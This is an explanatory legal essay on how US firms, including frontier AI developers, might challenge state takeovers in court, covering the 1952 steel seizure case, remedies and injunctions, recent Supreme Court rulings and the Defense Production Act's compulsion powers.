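# Litigation and constitutional challenges as defenses against state seizure of firms

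## What counts as a takeover and what a court can do about one

Governments have taken control of private companies in wartime, in banking crises and in disputes over foreign ownership. Their methods range from a single order the company must fill to outright nationalisation. All of these count as takeovers here, because the term covers any act by which a state gains control of a firm or its main assets, whether or not it ends up owning them. A firm that objects can go to court. In the United States, its chances depend on which law it says the government broke and what it asks the court to do. Both questions now matter to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, because a government may decide that such a model is too dangerous or too valuable to leave in private hands.

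### Forms of takeover

Takeovers differ in how much they leave to the owners. Roughly from lightest to heaviest, they are:

| Form | What the government does | Who owns the firm afterwards | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled order | Commands the firm to accept, prioritise or perform work | The same owners | The same managers |
| Exclusion used as pressure | Bars the firm's products from government systems and contracts, or threatens to, until the firm accepts its terms | The same owners | The same managers |
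| Forced sale | Orders the owners to sell, usually to a buyer it approves | New private owners | Whomever the new owners choose |
| Government stake | Acquires shares, or a "golden share" that carries special vetoes | Private owners and the government together | The same managers, subject to the government's votes or vetoes |
| Appointed manager | Puts a receiver or conservator in charge | The same shareholders, at least on paper | The appointee |
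| Seizure | Takes possession of the firm's property | The same owners still hold title | Officials, or managers acting on their orders |
| Full ownership | Acquires all the shares or assets | The government | The government |

The ranking is only rough. A firm might well prefer having the government own a tenth of its stock to having to fill a government order that ties up all its computers. Exclusion can also do more damage than its place near the top suggests, since other customers may follow the government's lead. One means of exclusion is the supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets a US agency bar a supplier's products from its systems and contracts.

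The US government is again taking stakes in private firms. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* describes how the Trump administration took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel and required a golden share in U.S. Steel before letting a Japanese company buy it. That share reportedly gives the government a permanent say over moving the company's seat abroad, cutting planned investment or relocating jobs. Full ownership is harder to achieve by executive action alone, because under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 an agency may acquire a corporation to act as its agency only if a law specifically authorises it.

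In both of those deals the company agreed, perhaps under duress, and companies that agree seldom sue. Lawfare lists others who might: a firm that lost a grant or licence because it refused to hand over shares, a competitor, or a shareholder whose holding shrank. All of them would face procedural hurdles. Litigation is therefore mostly a defence for firms that refuse a deal.

A capability trigger is a rule or decision under which the state takes control once it finds that an AI model can do a specified dangerous or strategic thing. For example, Congress might pass a law requiring the Secretary of Energy to take custody of a model's weights if a government laboratory finds that the model can break into a power grid's control systems without human help. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Taking the weights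 would be a seizure, but the same finding could just as easily trigger a compelled order or a forced sale. If the president made the rule alone, without a statute, the developer would have a much better case.

### The grounds for a suit

A firm can bring an ultra vires claim, from the Latin for "beyond the powers", which asks the court to decide whether any law allowed the official's action. Federal officials, including the president, must trace each power they use to an act of Congress or to the Constitution. The steel companies won on this argument in 1952 after President Truman seized their mills. Such claims still succeed. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Supreme Court found no authority for the president's tariffs in the emergency-powers statute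 he had invoked. A firm can strengthen the claim with the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency or president claiming vast power under a statute to show that Congress clearly granted it.

Shah (2026), in *The Right Standard for Ultra Vires Claims*, distinguishes two tests for claims that an official exceeded their legal authority. Under the ordinary test, a court asks only whether the law authorised the act, as the Supreme Court did in 1902 after the postmaster general withheld a business's mail. The heightened test, which dates from 1958, requires the plaintiff to show that the official broke a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the heightened test to a challenge to a nuclear-waste licence and likened such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a last desperate throw in American football.

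Shah, a civil liberties lawyer who filed a brief on the point, argues that the heightened test applies only where Congress has created its own route for judicial review and the plaintiff is trying to bypass it. The government wants the test applied far more widely. It has argued that the general statute on suits against agencies is such a route, and that suits over the president's acts must meet the heightened test because the statute does not cover him. Shah answers that the Court applied no heightened test when it reviewed a presidential seizure in the steel case. That is a strong reply for a firm facing a takeover, but courts have not settled the question in its favour. In one order, the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, warned that a plaintiff with an ultra vires claim against the president "faces several, substantial obstacles". Just Security had still counted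 176 such cases against the administration by the end of July 2026, and its list of recent successes includes rulings against the deployment of the National Guard to Chicago and against a $100,000 visa fee.

When an agency acts rather than the president, a firm can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside agency action that is arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law. A firm can therefore win even where the agency plainly had the power to act, by showing that its reasoning was unsound. In the invented example, the developer could concede that the law is valid and argue that the laboratory's test was too shoddy to support the finding.

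A claim of denied process relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". The court decides whether the firm got notice and a chance to respond before it lost something the law protects. A statute can also require this. When President Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that the Federal Reserve Act entitled her to a hearing first. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the ruling means she should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A win of this kind can be short-lived, since the government may hold the hearing and then take the same action.

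Free speech is the narrowest of the grounds. To use the First Amendment, a firm has to show that the government acted to punish it for something it said, or to make it say something. Losing control of its business is not enough. The claim fits exclusion best, because the government often has wide freedom in choosing its suppliers and the firm may have little else to argue. The Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration's Grant Terminations* (2026) explains that even when the government is only handing out money, it may not attach conditions that force the recipient to give up its constitutional rights.

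The last claim is that the government has taken private property for public use without just compensation, which the Fifth Amendment also forbids. The court decides whether there was a taking and, if so, what the property was worth. The firm need not show that officials did anything else wrong, so the claim is attractive when Congress has authorised the takeover, but it has a drawback.

### An order to stop, or money afterwards

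A court can issue an injunction ordering officials to stop or undo a takeover, or it can leave the takeover in place and award the owner compensation.

A firm generally has to go to one court to block a seizure and another to get money for it. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, and Congress has consented only to certain kinds of claims. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets people sue agencies in federal district court for relief other than money damages. The Tucker Act of 1887 sends money claims above $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, has no general power to issue injunctions. The Tucker Act does not itself create a right to payment. *Court of Federal Claims*, a primer from the Sabin Center, a climate law institute at Columbia University, explains that the plaintiff must also point to a contract or to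 a "money-mandating" law, one that a court can fairly read as requiring the government to pay. The ban on uncompensated takings qualifies, but a firm that proves only that an agency reasoned badly will generally get no money.

In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), a Pennsylvania landowner objected to a local rule requiring her to open a family graveyard to the public. The Supreme Court held that an owner has a constitutional claim from the moment of the taking, for the property's full value at that time plus interest. But the Court added that governments "need not fear that courts will enjoin their activities" as long as the owner can get compensation afterward.

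The Court's explanation is historical. In the early United States, owners usually had no way to claim compensation for a taking, so they sought damages for past harm and an injunction to eject the government. In the 1870s state courts began to award compensation, and they stopped granting injunctions because money was now an adequate remedy. The Tucker Act made compensation available for federal takings. A firm therefore cannot use even a perfect takings claim to keep its property, unless Congress has somehow closed off payment. Otherwise, to stop the takeover, it must prove that the government broke some other law.

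The firm can hardly seek both remedies at once, because a federal statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case while another court has one on substantially the same facts. In a 2025 opinion on cancelled research grants, Justice Barrett accepted that plaintiffs might have to bring their claims one after the other. Waiting is risky too, because a money claim expires after six years and an earlier suit does not pause that deadline. In 2015, Ministerio Roca Solida, a religious ministry, complained to the Supreme Court that this combination forced it to give up one constitutional right to vindicate another. The ministry was arguing its own case, but any firm whose first suit drags through several appeals would have the same problem.

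The government also uses the split between the courts as a defence. In *Climate United Fund v. Citibank*, the recipients of $20 billion in climate grants sued after the Environmental Protection Agency tried to cancel the grants and take back money already in their accounts. The agency replied that this was a contract dispute and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit agreed in September 2025 and threw out the recipients' injunction. The Sabin Center objected that the panel had read the suit as a demand that the government perform its contracts, then sent it to a court that cannot order performance. The full court restored the injunction in August 2026. The Sabin Center's *A Big Win in Few Words* calls the decision a major victory but says there is good reason to think the Supreme Court would rule against the recipients.

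A developer that sells to the government should expect the government to raise this defence whenever a takeover grows out of their contract. The developer is in a stronger position if officials claim property it says it owns. *Megapulse v. Lewis*, an older appeals court decision cited in the Sabin Center's primer, allows a suit outside the Tucker Act to challenge officials' statutory authority to claim such property.

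### Preliminary injunctions and stays

A lawsuit can take years, while a takeover can be complete in a day. What a firm needs in the first week is a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the challenged action while the court decides the case. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), the firm must show four things:

- it is likely to win in the end;
- without the order it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, the kind that a later judgment cannot put right;
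- the balance of hardships tips in its favour;
- an injunction would serve the public interest.

A developer in the invented example should be able to show the second of these, since no court can make officials forget what they learned from a copied model. National security bears on the last two. *Winter* concerned the US Navy's training with sonar off California. Environmental groups said that the sonar injured whales and dolphins and that the Navy should first have prepared an environmental impact statement. Lower courts restricted the sonar. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law. It held that even if the groups were right and harm was likely, the need for realistic training outweighed that harm. Courts must show deference to military officers on the importance of a military interest, which means giving real weight to their judgment,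 but the Court added that military interests do not always prevail.

This is probably the most worrying precedent for a firm resisting a takeover justified on security grounds, though the firm could distinguish it. If the groups had won their legal claim, the Navy would have had to produce a document but could have kept using the sonar, so the injunction went beyond anything they stood to win. A firm that says the government had no power to seize its property is asking for the same relief it would get if it won the case.

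An injunction may still have no effect if a higher court stays it, and a government that loses in a lower court will usually ask for a stay immediately. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court explained that an injunction directs someone's conduct, whereas a stay suspends an order. The test for a stay is close to the test for an injunction, and the most important factors are likelihood of success and irreparable harm.

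The cases of two officials whom President Trump tried to dismiss in 2025 show how much can depend on whether a court order stays in force during an appeal. Both officials won in the district court, and in both cases the appeals court refused a stay. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* reports that the Supreme Court then suspended the order protecting Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission, long before it ruled on her case. Lisa Cook's injunction stayed in force, and she kept her seat at the Federal Reserve while the justices considered the matter. JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit ruled for the climate grantees by six votes to four but stayed its own judgment so that the agency could go to the Supreme Court.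 By then the grantees had been in court for seventeen months.

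## The steel seizure of 1952 and the limits on presidential power

American presidents had seized private businesses dozens of times before April 1952, when Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills. Justice Felix Frankfurter listed many of the earlier seizures in his opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court case brought by the steel companies. Woodrow Wilson took over eleven industrial facilities around the First World War, each time claiming authority from Congress. Franklin Roosevelt seized twelve before June 1943, when Congress gave him wider power to do so, and many more after that. None of these seizures had led to a Supreme Court ruling on whether a president could seize a business.

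### Montgomery Ward, 1944–45

Montgomery Ward, a Chicago mail-order and department-store company, came closest to getting one. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to obey the War Labor Board, the agency that settled wartime labour disputes. In April 1944 two soldiers carried him out of his office. The government gave the Chicago premises back within weeks, but Avery kept refusing, and in December Roosevelt ordered the Army to take over the company's properties in seven cities.

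Roosevelt relied mainly on the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which let the president seize plants, mines and facilities equipped to manufacture, produce or mine things useful to the war effort. The Act did not clearly cover a chain of shops. The government asked a federal court in Chicago to declare the seizure lawful, but in January 1945 the judge refused, because Ward distributed goods and the Act covered only businesses that produced them. The appeals court reversed him in June, reading "production" broadly enough to include Ward's business.

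The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement. The Army returned the properties in October 1945, and the Court then dismissed the case as moot. Ward had lost control of the properties for nearly ten months without getting a final ruling. The same could happen to any firm whose government intends to hold its property only temporarily, since the seizure may well end before the appeals do.

Truman could not use the 1943 Act. The wartime seizure powers had ended on 31 December 1946.

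### From the strike notice to the Supreme Court

The steel dispute was about pay. The United States was fighting in Korea, and the government was controlling wages and prices. On 18 December 1951 the United Steelworkers gave notice that its members would strike when their contracts ran out at the end of the month. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which could recommend terms but not impose them, and the union put off the strike. The board reported on 20 March 1952. The union accepted the board's proposals, but the companies rejected them because the government would not let them raise steel prices as much as they wanted. On 4 April the union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

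A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340. It directed the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. Under the order, the companies could keep collecting their revenues and paying dividends. They mainly lost their say over wages and working conditions, which Sawyer could now set. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

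The companies' lawyers were at a judge's house within half an hour of Truman's broadcast announcing the seizure. The next day another judge, Alexander Holtzoff, refused them a temporary order because he thought the balance of hardships favoured the government. The case then went to Judge David Pine. The companies argued mostly about their need for an injunction until a lawyer for Armco Steel, one of the companies, attacked the president's power to seize anything without Congress. Pine asked the government where that power came from. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge replied that it came from the president's inherent executive powers and not from any statute. Pine asked whether he meant that the Constitution limited Congress and the courts but not the executive. Baldridge said yes, though he could not name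 a case that supported this. The answer embarrassed the White House so much that Truman publicly acknowledged that the Constitution did limit him.

On 30 April Pine issued a preliminary injunction against the seizure, and the steelworkers walked out within minutes of the announcement. The same day the appeals court in Washington stayed the injunction by five votes to four, so the government kept the mills. On 3 May the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case without waiting for the appeals court to decide it. The justices left the government in possession but barred it from raising wages in the meantime. Union and company negotiators were meeting at the White House that day and seemed close to a deal. The news ended their progress, because the companies no longer had to fear that Sawyer would grant the raise himself.

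The Court heard argument on 12 and 13 May and upheld Pine's injunction by six votes to three on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. That is very fast for a constitutional case, but the government held the mills for almost all of those 55 days. The bar on wage increases probably helped the companies more during that time than Pine's injunction did.

### Why the companies could get an injunction at all

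Whatever the president's powers, the government argued, the companies did not need an injunction because they could claim full compensation in the Court of Claims if the seizure proved unlawful. In 2019, the Supreme Court took the same view of lawful takings in *Knick*.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Supreme Court, gave two reasons why the owners did not have to rely on suing for compensation later. Losses from the government running someone else's business are hard or impossible to measure, and earlier decisions cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything from the Court of Claims when officials had taken their property unlawfully. A firm that disputes an official's authority can therefore argue that the weaker that authority is, the less certain it is that the United States will have to pay, and the stronger the case for stopping the seizure immediately.

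The government also argued that the public interest in steel was too great for an injunction, whether or not the seizure was legal. Frankfurter rejected this argument because officials who claim a disputed power will nearly always say that the public interest requires it, so a court that looked no further would never review such a claim. He added that where Congress has already weighed the competing interests, a judge may not reweigh them in the name of equity. A firm would want to quote both points if the government cited *Winter*, the naval sonar decision, against an injunction. The government would probably reply that Frankfurter was writing only for himself.

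### Black's opinion and the opinions beside it

Black found that no statute gave the president power to seize the mills, and the government did not claim that one did. He found no such power in the Constitution either. The power to command the armed forces did not extend to taking private property at home to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. Truman could not rely on the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, because he was not executing any law. He had set his own policy and ordered his officials to carry it out, and under the Constitution only Congress can make law. Black gave no weight to what earlier presidents had done, writing that even if they had seized businesses without authority from Congress, it had not lost its power to make law.

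Four other justices joined Black's opinion, and a sixth, Tom Clark, agreed only with the result. All five also wrote separately, and most were less absolute than Black. William Douglas's position was closest to Black's. He reasoned that a seizure is a taking even if it lasts only a week, so the government must pay for it, as the Court had held a year earlier about a seized coal mine. Because only Congress can raise revenue, he concluded that only Congress can authorise a seizure or ratify one that the president has already carried out.

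Frankfurter declined to say what the president could have done if Congress had never legislated on the subject, or if the seizure had been for a short, fixed period and would lapse unless Congress approved it. Harold Burton pointed out that the country faced no imminent invasion or attack, and he left open what a president might do if it did. Clark, who had been Truman's attorney general, went furthest. He believed that the Constitution gives the president extensive authority in a grave national emergency, and that where Congress has laid down no procedure, the extent of that authority depends on how grave the emergency is. He voted against Truman only because Congress had laid down procedures.

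A frontier AI developer has most reason to fear Clark's view. A president who seized a developer's model weights would surely argue that the model was an unprecedented emergency and that Congress had written no procedure for it. Black and Douglas would still have required a statute, but the other four justices in the majority might not have.

### Jackson's three categories

Robert Jackson's opinion has had more influence than Black's. He had advised Roosevelt as attorney general and distrusted simple rules about presidential power, which he thought rose and fell with what Congress had done. He sorted cases into three groups:

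1. The president acts with the express or implied authority of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, because it includes everything he has in his own right and everything that Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president can rely only on his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may both have authority, or where nobody is sure who does. Jackson thought that events would usually decide such cases, more than legal theory.
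3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress has no say over the matter.

The government had admitted that no statute authorised the steel seizure, so it could not claim Congress's support. Justice Jackson also found that Congress had not left the question open. It had passed three sets of rules on when the government may take over private property, and Truman had followed none of them. Jackson therefore placed the seizure in the lowest of his three categories of presidential power, where the president almost always loses.

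The government had also relied on precedent, above all Roosevelt's seizure of a North American Aviation plant in California in June 1941. This was awkward for Jackson, who had overseen that seizure and defended it in public. He replied that the two cases differed decisively, and that a judge could not treat a lawyer's statements to the press as authority even if he had been the lawyer. He also rejected the claim that an emergency creates its own power. The framers knew about emergencies, he wrote, and probably suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He cited Germany between the wars, where governments used a power to suspend individual rights more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler obtained a suspension that never ended.

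Jackson's categories are hard to apply because the result depends largely on how the court describes the subject. Suppose a president seized a developer after a laboratory found its model dangerous. The government would describe the subject as dangerous AI, on which Congress might have passed nothing relevant, and place the case in the zone of twilight. The developer would describe it as the seizure of private businesses, on which Congress has legislated for over a century. In 1952 the Supreme Court used a broad description like the developer's, though this was easier because Congress had debated almost exactly the situation Truman faced.

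### Vinson's dissent

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, would have upheld the seizure. He thought Truman was carrying out the will of Congress. Since the attack on South Korea in June 1950, Congress had appropriated $130 billion for American defence and military aid to allies. It had drafted men into the forces and approved treaties that committed the country to defend others. All of this required steel, and demand had outrun supply even before the war. Vinson thought the president had a duty to carry out those programmes, and that by keeping the mills open he preserved the situation until Congress could decide what to do.

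Vinson's argument is better than the one Baldridge made to Judge Pine, and a future government would be wise to use it instead. It could point to everything Congress has spent on military AI and say that the takeover serves those programmes. Frankfurter had already answered this argument when he wrote, "The need for new legislation does not enact it." The president had never asked Congress for a power to seize the mills. Vinson's reasoning also has no obvious limit, since almost every large industry has some defence programme that depends on it.

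### What Congress had refused, and what Truman left unused

Congress considered this power in 1947. Telephone and coal strikes the winter before had alarmed it, and the wartime seizure powers had just expired. In the debates on what became the Taft–Hartley Act, a House member proposed letting the president seize any industry where a stoppage threatened public health or security. The House rejected the proposal by more than three to one. The Senate's labour committee also considered a general seizure power and decided that Congress should instead pass a law for each emergency. Frankfurter treated the refusal as though Congress had written a prohibition into the Act, telling the president, "You may not seize", and inviting him to ask for the power if he needed it.

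A firm today should not lean too hard on a refusal of that kind. A vote against an amendment is not a law, and members may vote against the same proposal for different reasons. The present justices are also much less interested in such history. When the Court ruled on the president's emergency tariffs in 2026, only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson said that she would consult the committee reports behind the statute. The laws that Congress did pass are firmer ground, and here too Truman was in trouble. He had three statutes available:

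- The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 let him appoint a board of inquiry and ask a court to block the strike for 80 days. If that failed, he was to report to Congress.
- The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him order goods for the armed forces and seize the plant of a producer that refused or failed to supply them.
- The Defense Production Act of 1950 let him requisition or condemn property under certain conditions.

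Truman disliked the Taft–Hartley Act, which Congress had passed over his veto, and he blamed the companies more than the union. His lawyers argued that he had met the purpose of the Act anyway, because the Wage Stabilization Board had delayed the strike for 99 days. Clark called that argument "somewhat hyperbolic" and said it made no difference, since the Act gave no power of seizure. The government told the Court that the Defense Production Act's procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

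That explanation seriously damaged the government's case, because the conditions in these statutes protected owners and Truman was asking the Court to let him seize their property without meeting those conditions. Frankfurter found that Congress had authorised seizures at least sixteen times since 1916 and had added limits every time, such as a fixed period, a defined emergency or a prior refusal by the owner. Clark cited *Little v. Barreme* (1804) for the same principle. During the hostilities with France at the end of the eighteenth century, Congress allowed the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports, and the president instructed the navy to seize ships coming from those ports as well. The Court held that his instructions could not make such a seizure lawful, because Congress had specified which ships the navy could take.

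### What happened to the mills

Truman gave the mills back at once, and the steelworkers went on strike again. The dispute involved about 560,000 people. The strike lasted 53 days and ended on 24 July, on essentially the terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

The companies won the case but then lost much of what they had been fighting over. The ruling protected their control of their property, and with it their right to bargain, but did not guarantee them a favorable settlement. An AI developer could face a similar outcome. Even if a court returned its model weights, the government would still be a large customer and a regulator, and it might well be able to get much of what it wanted by other means.

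### Dames & Moore and the argument from acquiescence

The government's best later precedent is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm, was suing Iranian state bodies over unpaid work. To free the American hostages in Tehran, the United States had agreed to end such lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal. President Reagan then suspended the claims by executive order. The Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on foreign threats, did not authorise the suspension. It upheld the order anyway, because presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments and Congress had known of the practice and acquiesced in it.

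A government could try the same argument for takeovers, since presidents have seized many businesses, but Frankfurter's opinion shows how hard that would be. He accepted that a long, unbroken practice, known to Congress and never before questioned, can become part of the president's power. His example was a 1915 case about public land, which presidents had withdrawn from sale or settlement 252 times over 80 years without a statute or any objection from Congress. Wilson had claimed authority from Congress for all of his industrial seizures. Of Roosevelt's first twelve, three had a statute behind them and six came after Congress declared war. Frankfurter thought the remaining three, all made between June and December 1941, proved very little.

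*Dames & Moore* also looks weaker as a precedent than it once did. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court's tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision "exceedingly narrow" and listed the passages where the Court had warned in 1981 against drawing general rules from it. *Dames & Moore* concerned claims against a foreign state and the settlement of an international crisis, not an American company's own business.

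### The tariff case and the major questions doctrine

Truman's lawyers in the steel case claimed inherent power and admitted that they had no statute, whereas President Trump's lawyers in the tariff case relied on a statute, IEEPA, and admitted that the president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. In a takeover of an AI developer, the government would probably claim both statutory and inherent power.

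The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies once the president has declared a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. It lets him "regulate" imports, among other things. Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on goods from almost every country and changed the rates repeatedly. The total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the statute did not authorize tariffs. Its list of presidential powers does not include tariffs or duties. When Congress had granted tariff power in other laws, it had done so explicitly and had usually capped the rate or duration. No other president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the half-century since Congress passed it.

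Three justices, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. The doctrine requires a clear grant of power from Congress, so they did not accept a vague phrase that could be read the president's way. Roberts considered the size of the claimed power, whether earlier presidents had ever found it in the statute, and its economic and political stakes. The Court had used the same approach to block a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt and a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. The government said the tariffs involved trillions of dollars.

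Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but saw no need for the major questions doctrine, because ordinary statutory interpretation gave the same answer. The part of Roberts's opinion that applied the doctrine was therefore two votes short of a majority, and the law firm Dorsey describes it as non-precedential. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) counts three camps on the Court. Gorsuch complained that Kagan's group had borrowed the doctrine's ideas without using its name. Even the doctrine's supporters disagree about what it is, and the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) found that four separate opinions embraced it in different ways.

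These divisions matter to a firm that needs five votes. The three dissenters, Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would not apply the major questions doctrine to statutes on foreign affairs. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, but he accepted that Congress may mean to give the president wide discretion in other matters of foreign affairs or national security. The government would certainly argue that an AI model able to attack a power grid is one of those matters. The refusal by Roberts's group to exempt emergency statutes would help the firm, but its lawyers would do better to begin with the argument from the statute's text, which persuaded six justices, and use the doctrine as support.

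A president might try to use IEEPA against a developer with foreign shareholders, because the Act reaches any property in which a foreign national has an interest. The government would rely on the provision that lets him "direct and compel" the use or transfer of such property. The firm would answer that the provision does not list taking possession of an American company and running it, and that Congress names such a power when it wants to grant it, as it did in 1943 and 1948. After the tariff ruling, the firm seems to have the stronger argument, but it could still lose, because the Court expressly declined to say how far the president's power to regulate imports under the Act extends.

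The case also shows how procedure can defeat or delay a challenge. The two small businesses for which it is named had sued in the wrong court, so the justices ordered their suit dismissed and ruled in a parallel case that other businesses and twelve states had brought in the Court of International Trade. Both groups had won in the lower courts, but those courts had stayed their own decisions. The tariffs therefore remained in effect until the Supreme Court ruled, as the Congressional Research Service notes, whereas the steel companies had waited less than two months for a ruling.

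### A seizure with a statute behind it

*Youngstown* does not protect a firm from a seizure that Congress has authorised. Black wrote that Congress can authorise the taking of private property for public use. Douglas had no doubt that the government could condemn a whole industry if Congress chose to and paid for it. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would be supported by "the strongest of presumptions and the widest ...", and that anyone who attacked it would carry a heavy burden. If Congress passed a law with a capability trigger and the president followed it, the seizure of a developer would fall in Jackson's first category, and *Youngstown* would support the government.

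A firm in that position would have to argue, as Montgomery Ward did, that the statute does not cover it, or, as the steel companies did, that the president skipped a condition. Either argument can succeed, but Congress can close off both by writing a better law. Douglas thought that Congress could also ratify a seizure that began without authority, though in 1952 it chose not to. Some existing statutes may also be enough to authorize a seizure. The requisition title that Truman found too cumbersome has lapsed, but some laws still allow the government to seize a plant whose owner will not fill its orders.

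## The Defense Production Act: what it can compel and how challenges to it have fared

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and presidents have used parts of it ever since. It is probably the first law the US government would turn to if an AI developer refused to supply something the government wanted. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

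### The titles of the Act and its expiry date

The Act originally had seven titles. Congress let four of them expire in 1953: Title II on requisitioning property, Title IV on prices and wages, Title V on labour disputes and Title VI on credit. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain:

- Title I lets the president require firms to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work.
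- Title III lets him offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to firms that expand production.
- Title VII contains definitions, a power to collect information and rules for voluntary agreements between the government and industry.

Presidents often invoke the Act without compelling anyone to do anything. In April 2026 President Trump used Title III to support natural gas supply. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that a presidential memo on munitions, issued during the war with Iran, relied on voluntary agreements. President Biden did use Title VII to require AI developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, under a since-rescinded executive order. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a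 wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention.

Most of the Act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. Congress missed the deadline of 30 September 2025, then in November extended the Act to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A later extension ran to 30 September 2026. On 2 September, Trump signed a stopgap spending law that extended the Act, including Title I, to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026).

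If Congress misses the December deadline, the president will lose the power to issue new orders under Title I. Four provisions do not expire: the ban on using the Act to control wages or prices without Congress's approval, the protection from liability, the rules for voluntary agreements, and the law on reviewing foreign investments.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 and limit the president's use of Title I priority powers to a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency that the government had formally declared. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The change would give an AI developer little protection, because the president declares national emergencies himself.

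### What Title I lets the president order

The power to compel comes from 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a), which first allows the president to require that any contract he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take precedence over a firm's other contracts. The Pentagon does this routinely through rated orders, which carry a code indicating that the supplier must fill them first. For an AI developer, a rated order might give the government priority for computing time on a model that the developer already sells. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, regards this power as well established.

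To assure that priority, the Act also lets the president require anyone he finds capable of performing a contract to accept it. A firm could argue that this stated purpose limits the power, because Congress meant only to stop suppliers from escaping priority by turning orders down, not to let officials commission whatever they liked. The clause excludes contracts of employment, so the president cannot use it to conscript a developer's engineers, though he can order the company that employs them to do the work.

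Allocation is the last and broadest of these powers. It lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much they get and on what conditions, whenever he thinks national defence calls for it. During the Korean War the government used it to divide aluminium, copper and other metals between military and civilian producers. The government has hardly used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, whose work Rozenshtein draws on. The Act's wording is broad enough for officials to claim a share of a developer's data centres. They might also claim the model weights, since the Act defines materials to include products and some technical information. No court has ruled on how far the allocation power extends.

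The phrase "national defense" also does little to limit the president. The Act defines it to cover military and energy production, homeland security, space, and the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that could break into a power grid would easily fall within that definition.

The Act lets the president control the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. An order to one developer would probably not require these findings, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition for any use of Title I.

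A firm that receives a rated order can find its grounds for refusing in a Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13. It must reject an order that it cannot fill by the date requested, and offer the earliest date it can manage. Unless the department directs otherwise, it may also reject an order if:

- the buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for an item the firm does not supply or a service it does not perform;
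- the firm makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years;
- the buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item itself;
- filling the order would break another rule or order that the department has issued under the same powers.

The own-use ground could matter a great deal to a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal research. But the words "unless otherwise directed by Commerce" allow the department to remove any of these grounds in a particular case. The firm would then have to argue that the statute itself does not authorize the order.

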